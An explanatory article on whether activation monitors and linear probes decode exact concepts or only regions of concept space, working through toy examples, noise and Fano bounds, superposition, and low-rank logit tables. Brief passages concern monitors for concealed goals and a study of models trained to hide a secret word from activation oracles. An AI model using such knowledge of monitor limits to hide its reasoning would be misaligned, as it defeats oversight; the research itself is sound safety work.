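# Low-rank structure in model internals and whether monitors recover exact concepts or regions of concept space

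## What is a monitor reading when it decodes a concept?

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. It then updates these lists in a series of processing blocks called layers. Some models have 30 layers or fewer and others have 80 or more, according to *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand, 2026). The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. It is a vector, a point in a space with one dimension for each number, typically several thousand in total.

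A monitor is any procedure that reads activations and reports what they represent. Researchers build monitors because activations can contain information that never reaches the output, such as a concealed goal. When a model represents emerald, a monitor might recover that exact concept, or only that the concept is some shade of green. One proposed reason to expect the coarser result is that the signal is low rank, meaning it passes through few dimensions, so similar concepts look alike.

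### A concept direction and its score

The simplest monitors assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, one of a family of claims called the linear representation hypothesis. To find the direction, a researcher takes the average activation over texts that contain the concept and subtracts the average over similar texts that do not.

Suppose each activation had only three numbers. Activations average (5, 2, 3) for texts about emerald objects and (2, 2, 2) for similar texts with no colour. The difference, (3, 0, 1), is the concept direction for emerald. To score a new activation, the monitor takes its dot product with the direction, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. An activation of (4, 1, 3) scores 12 + 0 + 3 = 15. The two averages score 18 and 8, so a cut-off halfway between them, at 13, puts the new activation on the emerald side.

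A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains on labelled activations. A linear probe consists of a direction, learned in training, and a cut-off.

The direction need not account for much of the activation. Hazenoot and colleagues measured environmental, social and governance content in financial sentences. One of their methods used concept vectors and scored them by cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors after both are scaled to length one. For the leading concept vector, the average similarity was within 0.06 of zero for every topic and model. A sentence on the topic still scored higher than a sentence without it 81% to 98% of the time. A procedure that kept only the directions of greatest variation could easily discard a signal that small.

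A direction can also score well without being specific to the concept. In the toy space, the direction (1, 1, 1) has no special connection to emerald, yet the emerald average scores 10 along it and the colourless average scores 6. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) reports that random directions in real models detected concepts far better than chance, on average over 11 tasks. A probe can do well simply by memorising a label for each word. To control for this, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, train a second probe on randomly assigned labels and count only the margin by which the first probe beats it. Even a concept that passes this check may play no part in the model's predictions.

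### Rank and projection

We can add two more colours to the toy space, lime at (3, 0, −1) and crimson at (0, 3, 0), and stack the three directions as the rows of a matrix.

| Concept | Direction | After dropping the third number |
|---|---|---|
| emerald | (3, 0, 1) | (3, 0, 0) |
| lime | (3, 0, −1) | (3, 0, 0) |
| crimson | (0, 3, 0) | (0, 3, 0) |

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which its rows can vary. The original matrix has rank 3, since no row is a combination of the other two. The matrix on the right has rank 2.

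Singular values measure how much of the rows lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions, starting with the direction that captures the most. Here those directions are the three coordinate axes, so each singular value is the square root of the sum of the squared entries in one column. The values are about 4.2, 3 and 1.4.

Dropping the third number is a projection, a linear map that keeps the part of a vector lying in a chosen subspace and discards the rest. If the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, the projection of an activation $h$ is $UU^\top h$. Dropping the third number removes only 2 of the 29 units of squared length in the matrix, about 7%, but that 7% was the entire difference between emerald and lime.

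Matrices from real models rarely have exactly low rank. They have a few large singular values and a long tail of small ones, so researchers compute an effective rank. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) square the singular values, divide each square by the sum of the squares, and take the exponential of the entropy of the resulting shares. The toy matrix has an effective rank of 2.3 by this measure. An effective rank doesn't provide a natural cutoff between directions to keep and directions to discard. *A Conceptor by Any Other Name*, a forum post about representing personas, questions whether a tenth direction can be essential when the eleventh is useless, and proposes fading directions out gradually.

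### Emerald, a green, a colour

Concept space is a set of concepts with a measure of how similar any two are in meaning. A region is a group of concepts that are close in meaning. Zhao and Zhong, for example, group 30 colours into six hue families.

"Emerald", "a green" and "a colour" can all be true reports of the same activation, but the more specific reports rule out more. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) formalises this for monitors that produce text. If a statement is true of an activation, so is everything it entails. The informativeness of a statement $c$ is $-\log \mu(c)$, where $\mu(c)$ is the share of activations of which it is true. Suppose "emerald" were true of one activation in 1,024, "a green" of one in 64 and "a colour" of one in 8. Using base-2 logarithms, the reports would carry 10, 6 and 3 bits. "The model is processing text" is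 always true and carries 0 bits. If a scheme rewarded every true report equally, a monitor could earn the full reward by always giving that one.

A monitor's wrong answer can also identify the right region of concept space. If the concept is emerald and the monitor outputs "jade", the answer is false and about as specific as the correct one, but a reader who inferred only the color from it would be right. Tests that count only exact matches score "jade" the same as "Tuesday".

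How much detail a report needs depends on the alternatives in the test. It needs almost no detail to distinguish emerald from Tuesday, but nearly all of it to distinguish emerald from jade. *Elementary Condensation*, another forum post, describes a four-layer toy model in which one weighted sum of the internal numbers recovers the topic "animals" with 100% accuracy. The post then raises the question of how broadly to interpret the concept behind that score. The weighted sum could identify the topic perfectly without carrying any information about which animal is present.

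Concepts with similar meanings are close together in concept space, but their vectors may or may not be close together in activation space. In a geometric encoding they are, so a researcher who had located green and blue could predict roughly where teal would lie. In an idiosyncratic encoding, each concept's vector is arbitrary with respect to meaning, and the researcher has to learn every one separately. An encoding can also mix the two. In the toy space, for example, emerald and lime share a large "green" part, (3, 0, 0), and the small remainder that separates them could be an arbitrary code.

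### The inference from low rank to regions

Part of the idea grew out of work on subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model by training on unrelated output such as lists of numbers. A comment on the forum post *Subliminal Learning* floated the possibility that an attempt to transmit "owl" might yield only "bird", and that such slips could map a model's concept space. Zhao and Zhong later found a case of this kind: a teacher with the instruction to favour emerald could raise the student's probability of answering "green" by a larger factor than its probability of answering "emerald". They measured a student's answers, which is not the same as monitoring activations. But the forum post *Measuring Subliminal Trait Transfer with Confusion Matrices* describes the most predictive current theory as one in which the transferred traits are a low-rank or linear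 approximation of the teacher, and from there it is a short way to a general claim about monitors:

1. Something inside the model is low rank.
2. The signal that a monitor decodes is therefore a projection of the concept directions onto a few dimensions.
3. Similar concepts therefore land close together.
4. The monitor therefore recovers a region of concept space and not the concept.

Each step can fail while the others hold.

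The "something" in the opening premise covers very different objects. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure* (2025) finds that a large table of a model's output scores is close to low rank. Bau Lab's *It's Owl in the Numbers* starts from the fact that a vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens but an activation has only thousands of dimensions, so the tokens cannot all have perpendicular directions. This forces some tokens to overlap, but not the greens in particular, because thirty colours can easily have perpendicular directions in a few thousand dimensions.

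Low rank in part of a model can make the monitor's signal a lossy projection only if that part lies between the concept and the monitor. A probe on a middle layer, for example, does not read the output scores, so low rank in those scores does not affect it. Low rank in the activations themselves does not imply a loss either. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) includes a short derivation showing that if all activations lie in a subspace of $m$ dimensions, then $m$ or more random linear readings almost surely determine each activation exactly, because the map from the subspace to the readings is invertible. The derivation leaves out noise, which would matter in practice, but it shows that having few dimensions does not by itself mean losing detail, just as thirty colours can all have distinct positions on a flat sheet of paper.

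*MAxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) considers several ways to represent a category such as animals. One is a fixed offset plus an adjustable combination of a few directions. A natural reading is that the offset places an activation among the animals and the combination specifies which animal. On that reading, a monitor that used only the offset would detect the category but miss the information about the specific animal.

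There is also evidence that the part of a concept vector outside a chosen direction can matter. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studies when a model detects a concept, and splits concept vectors into the part along a single direction and the perpendicular remainder. For concepts the model usually detected, replacing the part along the direction with the same part from a concept it usually missed cut detection from 66.1% to 39.0%. Replacing the remainder instead cut it to 44.4%. If the two drops are a fair guide, projecting onto that one direction would discard nearly half of what detection depended on.

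Whether a projection merges similar concepts depends on which dimensions it keeps. Keeping the first and third numbers of the toy space is also a projection to rank 2, but it leaves emerald and lime exactly as far apart as before and reduces crimson's vector to zero. Under an idiosyncratic encoding, a projection can still make concepts collide, but emerald would be as likely to collide with Tuesday as with jade.

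Finally, concepts can be close together and still be distinct. If noise is small compared with the distance between emerald and lime, a monitor can still identify the right one.

### Missing from the signal, or missed by the reader

When a monitor outputs "a green" for emerald, the signal may lack the detail that separates emerald from other greens, or the monitor may fail to decode detail that is there.

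The toy space contains both cases. Adding the lime direction to the colourless average gives a lime activation of (5, 2, 1). It scores 16 on the emerald direction, above the cut-off of 13, so the monitor reports emerald. This error comes from the reader, because the third number is 3 for emerald and 1 for lime, and a probe trained on that contrast would separate them. If a projection removes the third number, both activations become (5, 2, 0), and no reader can tell them apart.

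*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) defines concept detection as the question of whether a model's internal representations retain information about a concept. Every test of this relies on some reader to decode the representations, so a failed test could mean either that the information is absent or that the reader missed it. But a reader that reliably identifies emerald, on activations it was not trained on and with proper controls, establishes that the detail is there.

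Linear probes can miss detail that the activations contain. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, consider activations that are sums of concept directions, with at most $k$ of $m$ possible features active at once. A non-linear procedure can recover the features exactly from on the order of $k \log(m/k)$ dimensions, while linear probes need a number that grows nearly as fast as $k^2$. When the number of dimensions falls between these two, the information is present but some linear probe must still get a feature wrong.

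Asking a model directly is another way to detect a concept, but the answers are often mediocre. Hazenoot and colleagues asked four models whether sentences concerned a given topic, and compared the answers with probes on the same models' activations. The probes were more accurate in all twelve comparisons. On governance, a probe on Gemma-4-31B-it classified 86.0% of 500 test sentences correctly, compared with 75.6% for the model's own answers. The probe had an advantage because it was trained on 1,000 sentences labelled according to the annotators' idea of governance, while the model had only a prompt.

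Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, come closer to isolating the reader's effect. They trained copies of a model to use a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", without disclosing it. They then tested these copies with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In the clearest condition, an oracle trained only on the original model named the secret word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a copy with a different secret word and 35% for oracles trained on a copy with the same secret word. All the oracles read the same models, so a loss of detail in those models' activations cannot explain the drop. Linear probes could still decode the word inside oracles that failed to say it.

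Bersia and Gaintseva also used a looser score that gave credit for close clues and associated words. The three kinds of oracle reached 99%, 86% and 51% on it. Answers that were near the secret word without naming it therefore rose from about 5% to about 15% with either kind of specialised training. "Near" is meant loosely, because a word associated with "moon" need not be similar to it in meaning. Still, the additional near misses came from retraining the oracle, while the signal it read stayed the same.

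## When does low rank make a monitor confuse similar concepts?

A small model of a single reading makes it possible to calculate the answer. Let $v$ be the vector of the concept that the language model is representing. The monitor receives

$$y = Pv + \text{noise},$$

where $P$ is a projection of rank $r$. The noise is a normally distributed random error with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each direction that $P$ keeps. It stands for everything else that shifts an activation from one text to the next, such as wording and position. Assume that the researcher has already measured the vectors of all the candidate concepts, so that the monitor only has to pick the one that produced $y$.

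### Without noise, one dimension is enough

If there is no noise and $P$ keeps only one direction $u$, every concept becomes one number, the dot product of $u$ with the concept's vector $v$. Two concepts receive the same number only if $u$ is exactly perpendicular to the difference between their vectors. Thirty colours form 435 pairs, so the directions that confuse any pair lie in at most 435 flat slices of the space, each with zero volume. A direction picked at random therefore gives all thirty colours different numbers with probability one.

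Low rank alone doesn't force a monitor to confuse concepts, or ensure that the concepts it does confuse are similar. In the toy space of emerald (3, 0, 1), lime (3, 0, −1) and crimson (0, 3, 0), adding up the three coordinates is a rank-one reading that gives 4 for emerald, 2 for lime and 3 for crimson. A monitor without noise could identify all three colours from that sum. But crimson's sum falls between those of the two greens, so it takes a smaller error to mistake emerald for crimson than for lime.

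A monitor that reads only the output of $P$ cannot distinguish two concepts that differ only in what $P$ discards, such as emerald and lime when the projection drops the third number. For every other pair, whether the monitor confuses them depends on the noise.

### Noise and crowding

Take two equally likely concepts that lie a distance $d$ apart after projection. The best a reader can do is to choose whichever is nearer to $y$. It goes wrong when the noise carries $y$ more than halfway towards the other concept, which happens with probability

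$$Q\!\left(\frac{d}{2\sigma}\right),$$

where $Q(x)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds $x$. The error is 50% when $d$ is zero, 16% when $d$ is $2\sigma$, 2.3% at $4\sigma$ and 0.13% at $6\sigma$. A projection can shorten the distance between two vectors but never lengthen it. For a given $\sigma$, then, projecting either raises the pairwise error or leaves it alone.

Low rank can make a monitor confuse concepts by crowding them together. A thousand concepts spaced evenly along a line of length 1 are 0.001 apart. The same thousand in a cube with sides of length 1, ten to a side, are 0.11 apart. With noise of $\sigma = 0.02$, a monitor confuses two neighbours on the line 49% of the time, which is close to guessing, and two neighbours in the cube 0.3% of the time. Few dimensions can therefore make concepts look alike, but only when there are many concepts and appreciable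 noise. The number of dimensions also doesn't determine which concepts end up as neighbours.

### Four concepts and three lines

Four concepts in a plane show how much the choice of subspace matters. Light green is at (1, 0.2), dark green at (1, −0.2), light red at (−1, 0.2) and dark red at (−1, −0.2). The first coordinate gives the category, green or red, and the second gives the shade. Two shades of one colour are 0.4 apart and two colours of one shade are 2 apart, so with $\sigma = 0.2$ and no projection, the errors are $Q(1)$ and $Q(5)$ respectively.

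| What the monitor receives | Shade error | Category error |
|---|---|---|
| both numbers | 0.16 | about 3 in 10 million |
| projection on the first axis | 0.5 | about 3 in 10 million |
| projection on the second axis | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| projection on the diagonal | 0.24 | 0.002 |

Even at full rank, this monitor almost never mistakes green for red but gets the shade wrong about one time in six. It recovers regions more reliably than exact concepts because of the noise and because the two greens were already close together. A researcher who saw this pattern in a real monitor could not conclude from it that there was a projection.

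Each of the other rows is a projection to rank one. After projection onto the first axis, the monitor can identify a color as green but not which green it is, as the argument from low rank predicts. After projection onto the second axis, it can distinguish dark from light as well as before but cannot distinguish dark green from dark red, even though they are five times as far apart in the original plane as the two greens.

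The diagonal runs in the direction (1, 1). Light green projects to 0.85 on it, dark green to 0.57, light red to −0.57 and dark red to −0.85, so all four concepts stay distinct. The two shades of each color are now 0.28 apart, and the nearest pair from different categories, dark green and light red, is 1.13 apart. The table gives the category error for that pair.

Only four lines in the plane merge any of the concepts exactly: the two axes, the line in the direction (0.2, 1), on which dark green and light red both land on zero, and that line's mirror image. A line at a random angle keeps the two greens next to each other about 87% of the time, because categories differ more than shades do in this plane. The rank is one in every case, so whether the regions are preserved depends on the choice of subspace.

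### How much one reading can carry

The pairwise formula handles two concepts at a time. Information theory gives a limit for the whole set of candidates. Let SNR be the signal-to-noise ratio, meaning the average variance of the projected concept vectors in each kept dimension, divided by the noise variance $\sigma^2$. One reading then carries at most

$$\frac{r}{2}\log_2(1 + \text{SNR})$$

bits about the concept. With $r = 4$ and an SNR of 15, that is $2 \times \log_2 16$, or 8 bits.

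Naming one of 1,000 equally likely concepts takes $\log_2 1000$, or 9.97 bits, so a monitor that gets at most 8 bits is left with at least 1.97 bits of uncertainty. Fano's inequality converts that uncertainty into a minimum error rate. Its usual form subtracts one bit and divides by the original 9.97, which gives 0.97/9.97. The monitor must therefore name the wrong concept at least about 10% of the time, however well its designers train it. The one bit subtracted is a convenient overestimate, and using the exact quantity instead raises the minimum to about 14%.

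If the 1,000 concepts are sorted into 50 regions of 20, naming the region takes only 5.6 bits, so the 8-bit limit doesn't rule out a monitor that always names the right region. If the rank falls to 2 with the same SNR, the limit falls to 4 bits. The monitor must then name the wrong concept at least 50% of the time and the wrong region at least 11% of the time. The same reasoning applies when an answer only has to be close to the truth. *Distance-based and continuum Fano inequalities with applications to statistical estimation* (2013) derives limits on how often an estimate can land within a chosen distance of the truth, and *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (2019) covers both exact and approximate recovery.

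Reporting a region takes fewer bits than reporting a concept, so it is easier to do within these limits. But the limits don't show that a low-rank monitor will report a region, because they restrict only the number of bits and not what the bits describe. For example, the second axis of the colour plane carries information only about shade.

The number of bits a representation can carry depends on its signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) as well as its rank. Eight dimensions with an SNR of 3 also carry at most 8 bits, as does a single dimension with an SNR of 65,535, where the signal's standard deviation is about 256 times the noise's. As the noise shrinks to zero, the limit grows without bound, which agrees with the earlier result that one noiseless dimension is enough.

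The limit also understates the error. Shade in the colour plane has an SNR of 1, so a reading carries at most half a bit about a distinction that takes one bit. By Fano's inequality, the error rate must be at least 11%, but even the best possible reader has an error rate of 16%.

### Averaging over tokens

If a concept stays active over $n$ tokens and the noise is independent between tokens, a monitor can average its readings to divide $\sigma$ by $\sqrt{n}$. In the full colour plane, averaging over four tokens reduces the shade error from 16% to 2.3%, and nine tokens reduce it to 0.13%. On the diagonal, where the shades are closer, sixteen tokens reduce the error from 24% to 0.2%.

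On the first axis, the shade error is 50% whether the monitor uses one token or averages a million, because both greens have the same projected vector. Averaging estimates that vector more precisely but adds no information about the shade. Averaging also doesn't remove noise that all the tokens share, such as the effect of the document's style.

Repeated readings through the same projection can't recover a direction it discards, but a reading from elsewhere in the model can help if its projection keeps different directions. For example, one reading on the first axis and one on the second together recover the whole plane. Suppose a monitor keeps outputting "a green" for emerald. If its errors shrink as tokens accumulate, the signal contained the detail but noise obscured it. If they don't, the likely causes are a discarded direction, shared noise or a reader that doesn't use the detail.

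### Why leading directions often carry broad categories

The colour plane does not show which directions a real signal would keep. Researchers usually compress a set of vectors by keeping the leading singular directions, which preserve the most variation. There is a theoretical reason to expect these directions to carry broad categories.

In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018, published in PNAS in 2019), Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli set out to explain why children tend to learn broad distinctions, such as between animals and plants, before fine ones. Their network learns to output the properties of the item it is given. It has two layers of weights and no non-linear steps, so they could solve the equations for its learning exactly.

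Their running example has four items: a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. To keep the arithmetic easy, we can suppose that all four grow, both animals move, both plants have roots, and each item also has one property of its own (the canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals). These properties form a table with a row for each property and a column for each item, with 1 where the item has the property and 0 where it does not. The singular directions of this table are easy to interpret.

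| Direction | Squared singular value |
|---|---|
| what all four items have in common | 7 |
| animals against plants | 3 |
| canary against salmon | 1 |
| oak against rose | 1 |

Keeping only the two leading directions replaces both the canary and the salmon with their average, which grows, moves, and has half the full value for flying and for swimming. The result still shows that the item is an animal, but not which one. The argument that low rank makes a monitor confuse similar concepts depends on this projection.

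Whatever the particular properties, the broad distinction is stronger than the fine ones whenever members of a category resemble each other more than they resemble outsiders. Let $q_1$ be the similarity of two items in the same category and $q_0$ the similarity of two items in different categories, on a scale where an item's similarity to itself is 1. The squared singular values are then proportional to $1 + q_1 - 2q_0$ for the broad distinction and $1 - q_1$ for each fine one, so the broad one is larger whenever $q_1 > q_0$. Saxe and colleagues prove the corresponding result for deeper trees, using a model in which each property starts with a random value at the root and passes down the branches with a small chance of flipping at each one.

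The strength of a distinction also affects when the network learns it. Starting from small random weights, the network learns a distinction with singular value $s$ in a time roughly proportional to $1/s$, so in the example it takes about 1.7 times as long to separate canary from salmon as to separate animals from plants. In between, it can tell animals from plants but not the canary from the salmon. In a simulation by Saxe and colleagues, the network's prediction that a salmon can fly rises during this period and later falls. The prediction rises because the network represents only "animal" at that stage, so it gives the salmon the properties of animals in general, including some that belong to the canary.

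By the end of training, this network has learned all four directions. The theory ranks distinctions by strength but has no cut-off, so a probe can still find a weak direction. Fine distinctions are lost only if something else removes them, such as a bottleneck, a researcher's decision to keep ten directions, or noise large enough to swamp them.

Saxe and colleagues also derive that, in a network that solves its task with the smallest possible weights, a distinction has strength $\sqrt{s}$ in the middle layer and $s$ in the output. In the output, the distinction between animals and plants is therefore 1.7 times as strong as the one between canaries and salmon, but in the middle layer it is only 1.3 times as strong. If language models behaved the same way, a monitor that reads their activations would have better access to fine distinctions than one that reads their outputs.

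The ordering reverses if a canary is more like an oak than a salmon. Then $q_1$ is below $q_0$ and the fine distinctions come first. Saxe and colleagues use this kind of reversal to explain why people learn and produce names at a middle level, such as "bird", more readily than "animal" or "robin".

Language models are neither linear nor trained on tables of properties, so the theory needs support from a setting closer to theirs. *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) studies next-token prediction, the task language models are trained on, by analyzing a table of which words can follow which contexts. For a small artificial language of sentences such as "The organism that hunts in groups is…", the table's first singular direction separates plants from animals, and the second separates mammals from other animals. Combining the signs of several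 directions picks out animals, then mammals, then felines. The analysis assumes that the vector for each context can take any value and that there are at least as many dimensions as words in the vocabulary, whereas real models have far fewer dimensions.

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, obtained a similar order from a different starting point. They assumed that two words appear near each other in text more often when they are close in WordNet, a database that arranges nouns from general to specific. For balanced trees of words, they proved that the strongest direction varies only with how general a word is, and that the next strongest directions split the tree from the top down. Their theory concerns word2vec, an older system that gives each word a fixed vector. In word2vec, the number of dimensions directly limits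 detail, because each added dimension brings in a weaker direction of the co-occurrence table.

Nava and Wyart then tested the prediction on trees of 15 words, in word2vec and in the language model Gemma 2B. In both, the leading directions matched the theory much better than they did after the researchers shuffled the words. For Gemma, they used the fixed vectors that turn its final activation into a score for each token. These vectors aren't activations, and the test left out ambiguous words, whose meaning depends on context. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025) reports that the leading directions of activations capture, for example, that a passage is broadly about physics, and raises the possibility that weaker ones encode finer distinctions. Singular values fall off faster in some parts of a model than in others, so the order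 the theory predicts may matter a great deal in some parts and hardly at all in others.

### Random projections

A projection on leading directions depends on the concepts. A random projection ignores them, and its effect on similar concepts is different.

The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma describes that effect. In the form given by *The Effectiveness of Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transform for High Dimensional Optimization With Adversarial Outliers* (2020), any $n$ points can be mapped into on the order of $\log n / \varepsilon^2$ dimensions without changing any squared distance between them by more than a fraction $\varepsilon$. A suitably scaled random matrix usually achieves this. The bound doesn't depend on the original number of dimensions. For 1,000 concepts and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.5, the constants in a standard proof give about 330 dimensions. *An Introduction to Johnson-Lindenstrauss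 Transforms* (2021) explains that, apart from constant factors, no method can guarantee this with fewer dimensions for almost the entire range of $\varepsilon$.

Suppose activations have 4,000 dimensions, with categories $10\sigma$ apart and shades $2\sigma$ apart. Keeping 1,000 random dimensions roughly halves every distance, while the noise in each kept direction stays the same. The category error rises from about 3 in 10 million to 0.6%, and the shade error rises from 16% to 31%. Averaging over four tokens returns both errors to their original values. If a projection onto the leading directions dropped shade instead, the category error would not change, but the shade error would be 50% and averaging would not reduce it.

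The random projection confuses shades more than categories only because the shades were closer together before the projection. Under an idiosyncratic encoding, the shades might not be closer together.

At very low rank, even a geometric encoding no longer reliably places similar concepts closer together than dissimilar ones. The squared distance between two randomly projected points varies around its expected value by a fraction of about $\sqrt{2/r}$, where $r$ is the number of dimensions kept. This is 10% for 200 dimensions, 20% for 50 and 100% for two. With only a few random dimensions, distant concepts can easily end up close together, as emerald and crimson did in the toy space. Lowering the rank of a random projection therefore makes a monitor's mistakes less certain to stay inside the right region.

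### Several concepts at once

So far we have assumed that each activation represents one concept. A phrase such as "a wet green bicycle" involves several concepts, and their vectors are summed in the activation. A monitor can then confuse concepts even without noise.

The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that even for two features in one dimension, recovery depends on which decoders are allowed. If feature A adds 1 to a reading and feature B adds 2, the four possible totals (0, 1, 2 and 3) identify exactly which features are active. But A is present at 1 and 3 and absent at 0 and 2, so no single cut-off can detect it. A linear probe for A therefore fails, even though the rank-one signal has lost no information.

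The storage results of Garg and colleagues concern this situation at scale. If $a_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, $z_j$ its strength and $b_i$ the probe for feature $i$, the probe's reading is

$$b_i \cdot \sum_j z_j a_j = z_i\,(b_i \cdot a_i) + \sum_{j \neq i} z_j\,(b_i \cdot a_j).$$

The last sum is interference, the probe's response to features other than its own. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) notes that scaling an activation magnifies the signal and the interference by the same factor, so a stronger activation doesn't overcome interference as it would noise. Averaging, which reduces noise, doesn't remove interference either as long as the same features stay active.

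Low rank forces errors here. The responses of every probe to every feature form a table whose diagonal entries should be close to 1 and the rest close to 0. Since every response passes through $d$ dimensions, the table has rank at most $d$. A theorem of Noga Alon implies that a table with ones on the diagonal and too low a rank must have a large entry off the diagonal. Garg and colleagues apply this theorem to every sufficiently large subset of the features, then use a counting argument to show that at least one probe responds noticeably to $2k$ other features. At least $k$ of those responses have the same sign, so a text that activates those $k$ features together gives the probe a wrong reading. The same limit holds, up to constant factors, when the features are either on or off and the probe has a cut-off.

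The required number of dimensions grows steeply with the number of active concepts. Garg and colleagues prove that random directions suffice. If interference of up to one half is acceptable, their formula gives about 5,700 dimensions for a million features with five active at once, and about 22,700 with ten active. These figures cover the worst case, in which all the interference has the same sign. For random directions in 4,000 dimensions, ten active features typically produce interference of about 0.05. With a hundred active, it is about 0.16, and interference would exceed one half by chance on nearly 800 of the million probes.

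Those false alarms would be scattered over unrelated concepts, and nothing in the lower-bound proof makes the interfering features similar in meaning either.

Features can also point in nearly the same direction without interfering. Garg and colleagues construct a set of such features that linear probes can still recover. Each feature's direction is the sum of a long part that all the features share and a short part of its own. If the shared part is three times as long as the feature's own part, the cosine similarity between any two features is about 0.9. A probe aligned with a feature's own part ignores the shared part. If each own part has length 1, two such features are still about 1.4 units apart, so with $\sigma = 0.2$ a reader would confuse them only about twice in 10,000 readings.

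## Which parts of a language model are low rank?

At least four things in a language model can be low rank: the matrix that turns activations into next-token scores, tables of those scores over many prompts, the activations themselves, and the changes that fine-tuning makes to the model's weights. Low rank in one implies little about the others, and only some of them can affect what a monitor reads.

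### From activations to next-token scores

After its last layer, a language model multiplies the activation by a fixed unembedding matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The logits determine the probability of each possible next token. Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, but its activations have only 4,096 dimensions. A table of its logits therefore has rank at most 4,096, however many prompts it covers. Researchers call this limit the softmax bottleneck.

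The bottleneck limits which combinations of scores are possible, but it doesn't remove information about the activation. Suppose an activation has three numbers and the vocabulary has four tokens, whose scores are the first number, the second, the third and the sum of all three. A table of these scores has four columns and rank 3, but the whole activation can be recovered from the first three scores. A probe also reads the activation before the model applies the matrix that produces the scores.

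### Scores over many prompts and continuations

Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2026), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, study a much larger table, which they call the extended logit matrix. Each row stands for a history, meaning a text that the model has already read. Each column stands for a future, meaning a text that might come next, paired with a token that might follow it. The entry for history $h$, future $f$ and token $z$ is

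$$\log P(z \mid h, f) \;-\; \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{z' \in V} \log P(z' \mid h, f),$$

where $V$ is the vocabulary. One row therefore describes how the model would behave along many possible continuations of the same history.

The softmax bottleneck doesn't force this table to have low rank, because it limits only the rank of each block of columns that belongs to a single future. Ten thousand futures give ten thousand blocks side by side, and each block can add new directions to the table's column space.

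A table of all possible texts would be impossibly large, so Golowich and colleagues sampled about 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures from short Wikipedia passages. Even that table would have had about 10 trillion entries, so they kept only the 50 most likely tokens for each future. They tested five trained models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, including Mamba, which doesn't use the transformer design behind most language models. In all five, the singular values roughly followed a power law, with the $i$-th proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$ and $\alpha$ between 0.536 and 0.573. For an untrained copy of OLMo-1b, $\alpha$ was 0.374.

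The value 1/2 matters because the squared singular values, $i^{-2\alpha}$, have a finite sum only if $\alpha$ is above it. A fixed rank then captures a fixed share of that sum, called the energy, however large the table grows. Below 1/2, the required rank grows in proportion to the table. The trained models have exponents only slightly above 1/2. Golowich and colleagues expect the same law to hold for larger tables, since it held for subtables of several sizes. They also note that the fitted exponent tends to fall slightly as the table grows. An exponent that starts at 0.536 might therefore fall below 1/2 for larger tables.

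### What approximate rank leaves out

The energy remaining after the $r$ leading directions is roughly proportional to $r^{1-2\alpha}$. If $\alpha = 0.6$, for example, increasing the rank tenfold multiplies the remaining energy by $10^{-0.2}$, or about 0.63. In an infinite table that followed this law exactly, rank 10 would leave out 56% of the energy, rank 100 would leave out 36% and rank 1,000 would leave out 22%. Leaving out only 1% would require a rank of nearly 6 billion.

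An exponent of 0.6 is generous. Applying the same formula to the measured exponents gives a slower decline:

| Model | Exponent | Share of the leftover that survives a tenfold increase in rank |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7b | 0.536 | 85% |
| OLMo-1b | 0.561 | 76% |
| Mamba-1.4b | 0.563 | 75% |
| Gemma-1b | 0.565 | 74% |
| Llama-1b | 0.573 | 71% |

Fine distinctions may lie in that leftover, just as the whole difference between emerald and lime lay in 7% of the energy of the toy matrix. But the leftover could also consist of quirks of wording, and measuring its energy can't show which it contains. Golowich and colleagues therefore measured how much a low-rank approximation changes the model's predictions, and found that this error also falls as a power law in the rank. However, they averaged the error over contexts, and the difference between emerald and lime affects the next word in very few of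 them, so an approximation could lose that difference while barely changing the average.

They also looked for the closest row to each history, and printed ten examples. A passage about an airstrip in Nigeria was closest to one about an airfield in Canada, and a German U-boat was closest to a German floatplane. Less obviously, a passage on airline deregulation was closest to one on a Green party. Similar texts therefore tend to have similar rows. The comparison used the original table, without reducing its rank, so low-rank approximation did not create the resemblance.

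### Generating from unrelated prompts

If the rows of a table depend on one another, the row for one prompt should be close to a weighted sum of the rows for other prompts. Golowich and colleagues used this to generate text, with a procedure they call LinGen:

1. Choose a target prompt and a large set of other histories.
2. Find the weights that make the other histories' rows add up as closely as possible to the target's row.
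3. Run the model on each of the other histories, followed by whatever text LinGen has generated so far. Add up the resulting scores using the weights, and sample the next token from the total.
4. Append that token to the generated text and return to step 3.

The experiment used OLMo-1b with 50 target prompts and 40,000 other histories, all from Wikipedia, and generated 15 tokens at a time. The difference between LinGen's predictions and the real model's was measured by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more.

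| Source of the predictions | Total divergence over 15 tokens |
|---|---|
| LinGen | 2.85 |
| OLMo-1b at the end of its first training stage | 6.46 |
| LinGen with weights fitted to the next token only | 10.79 |
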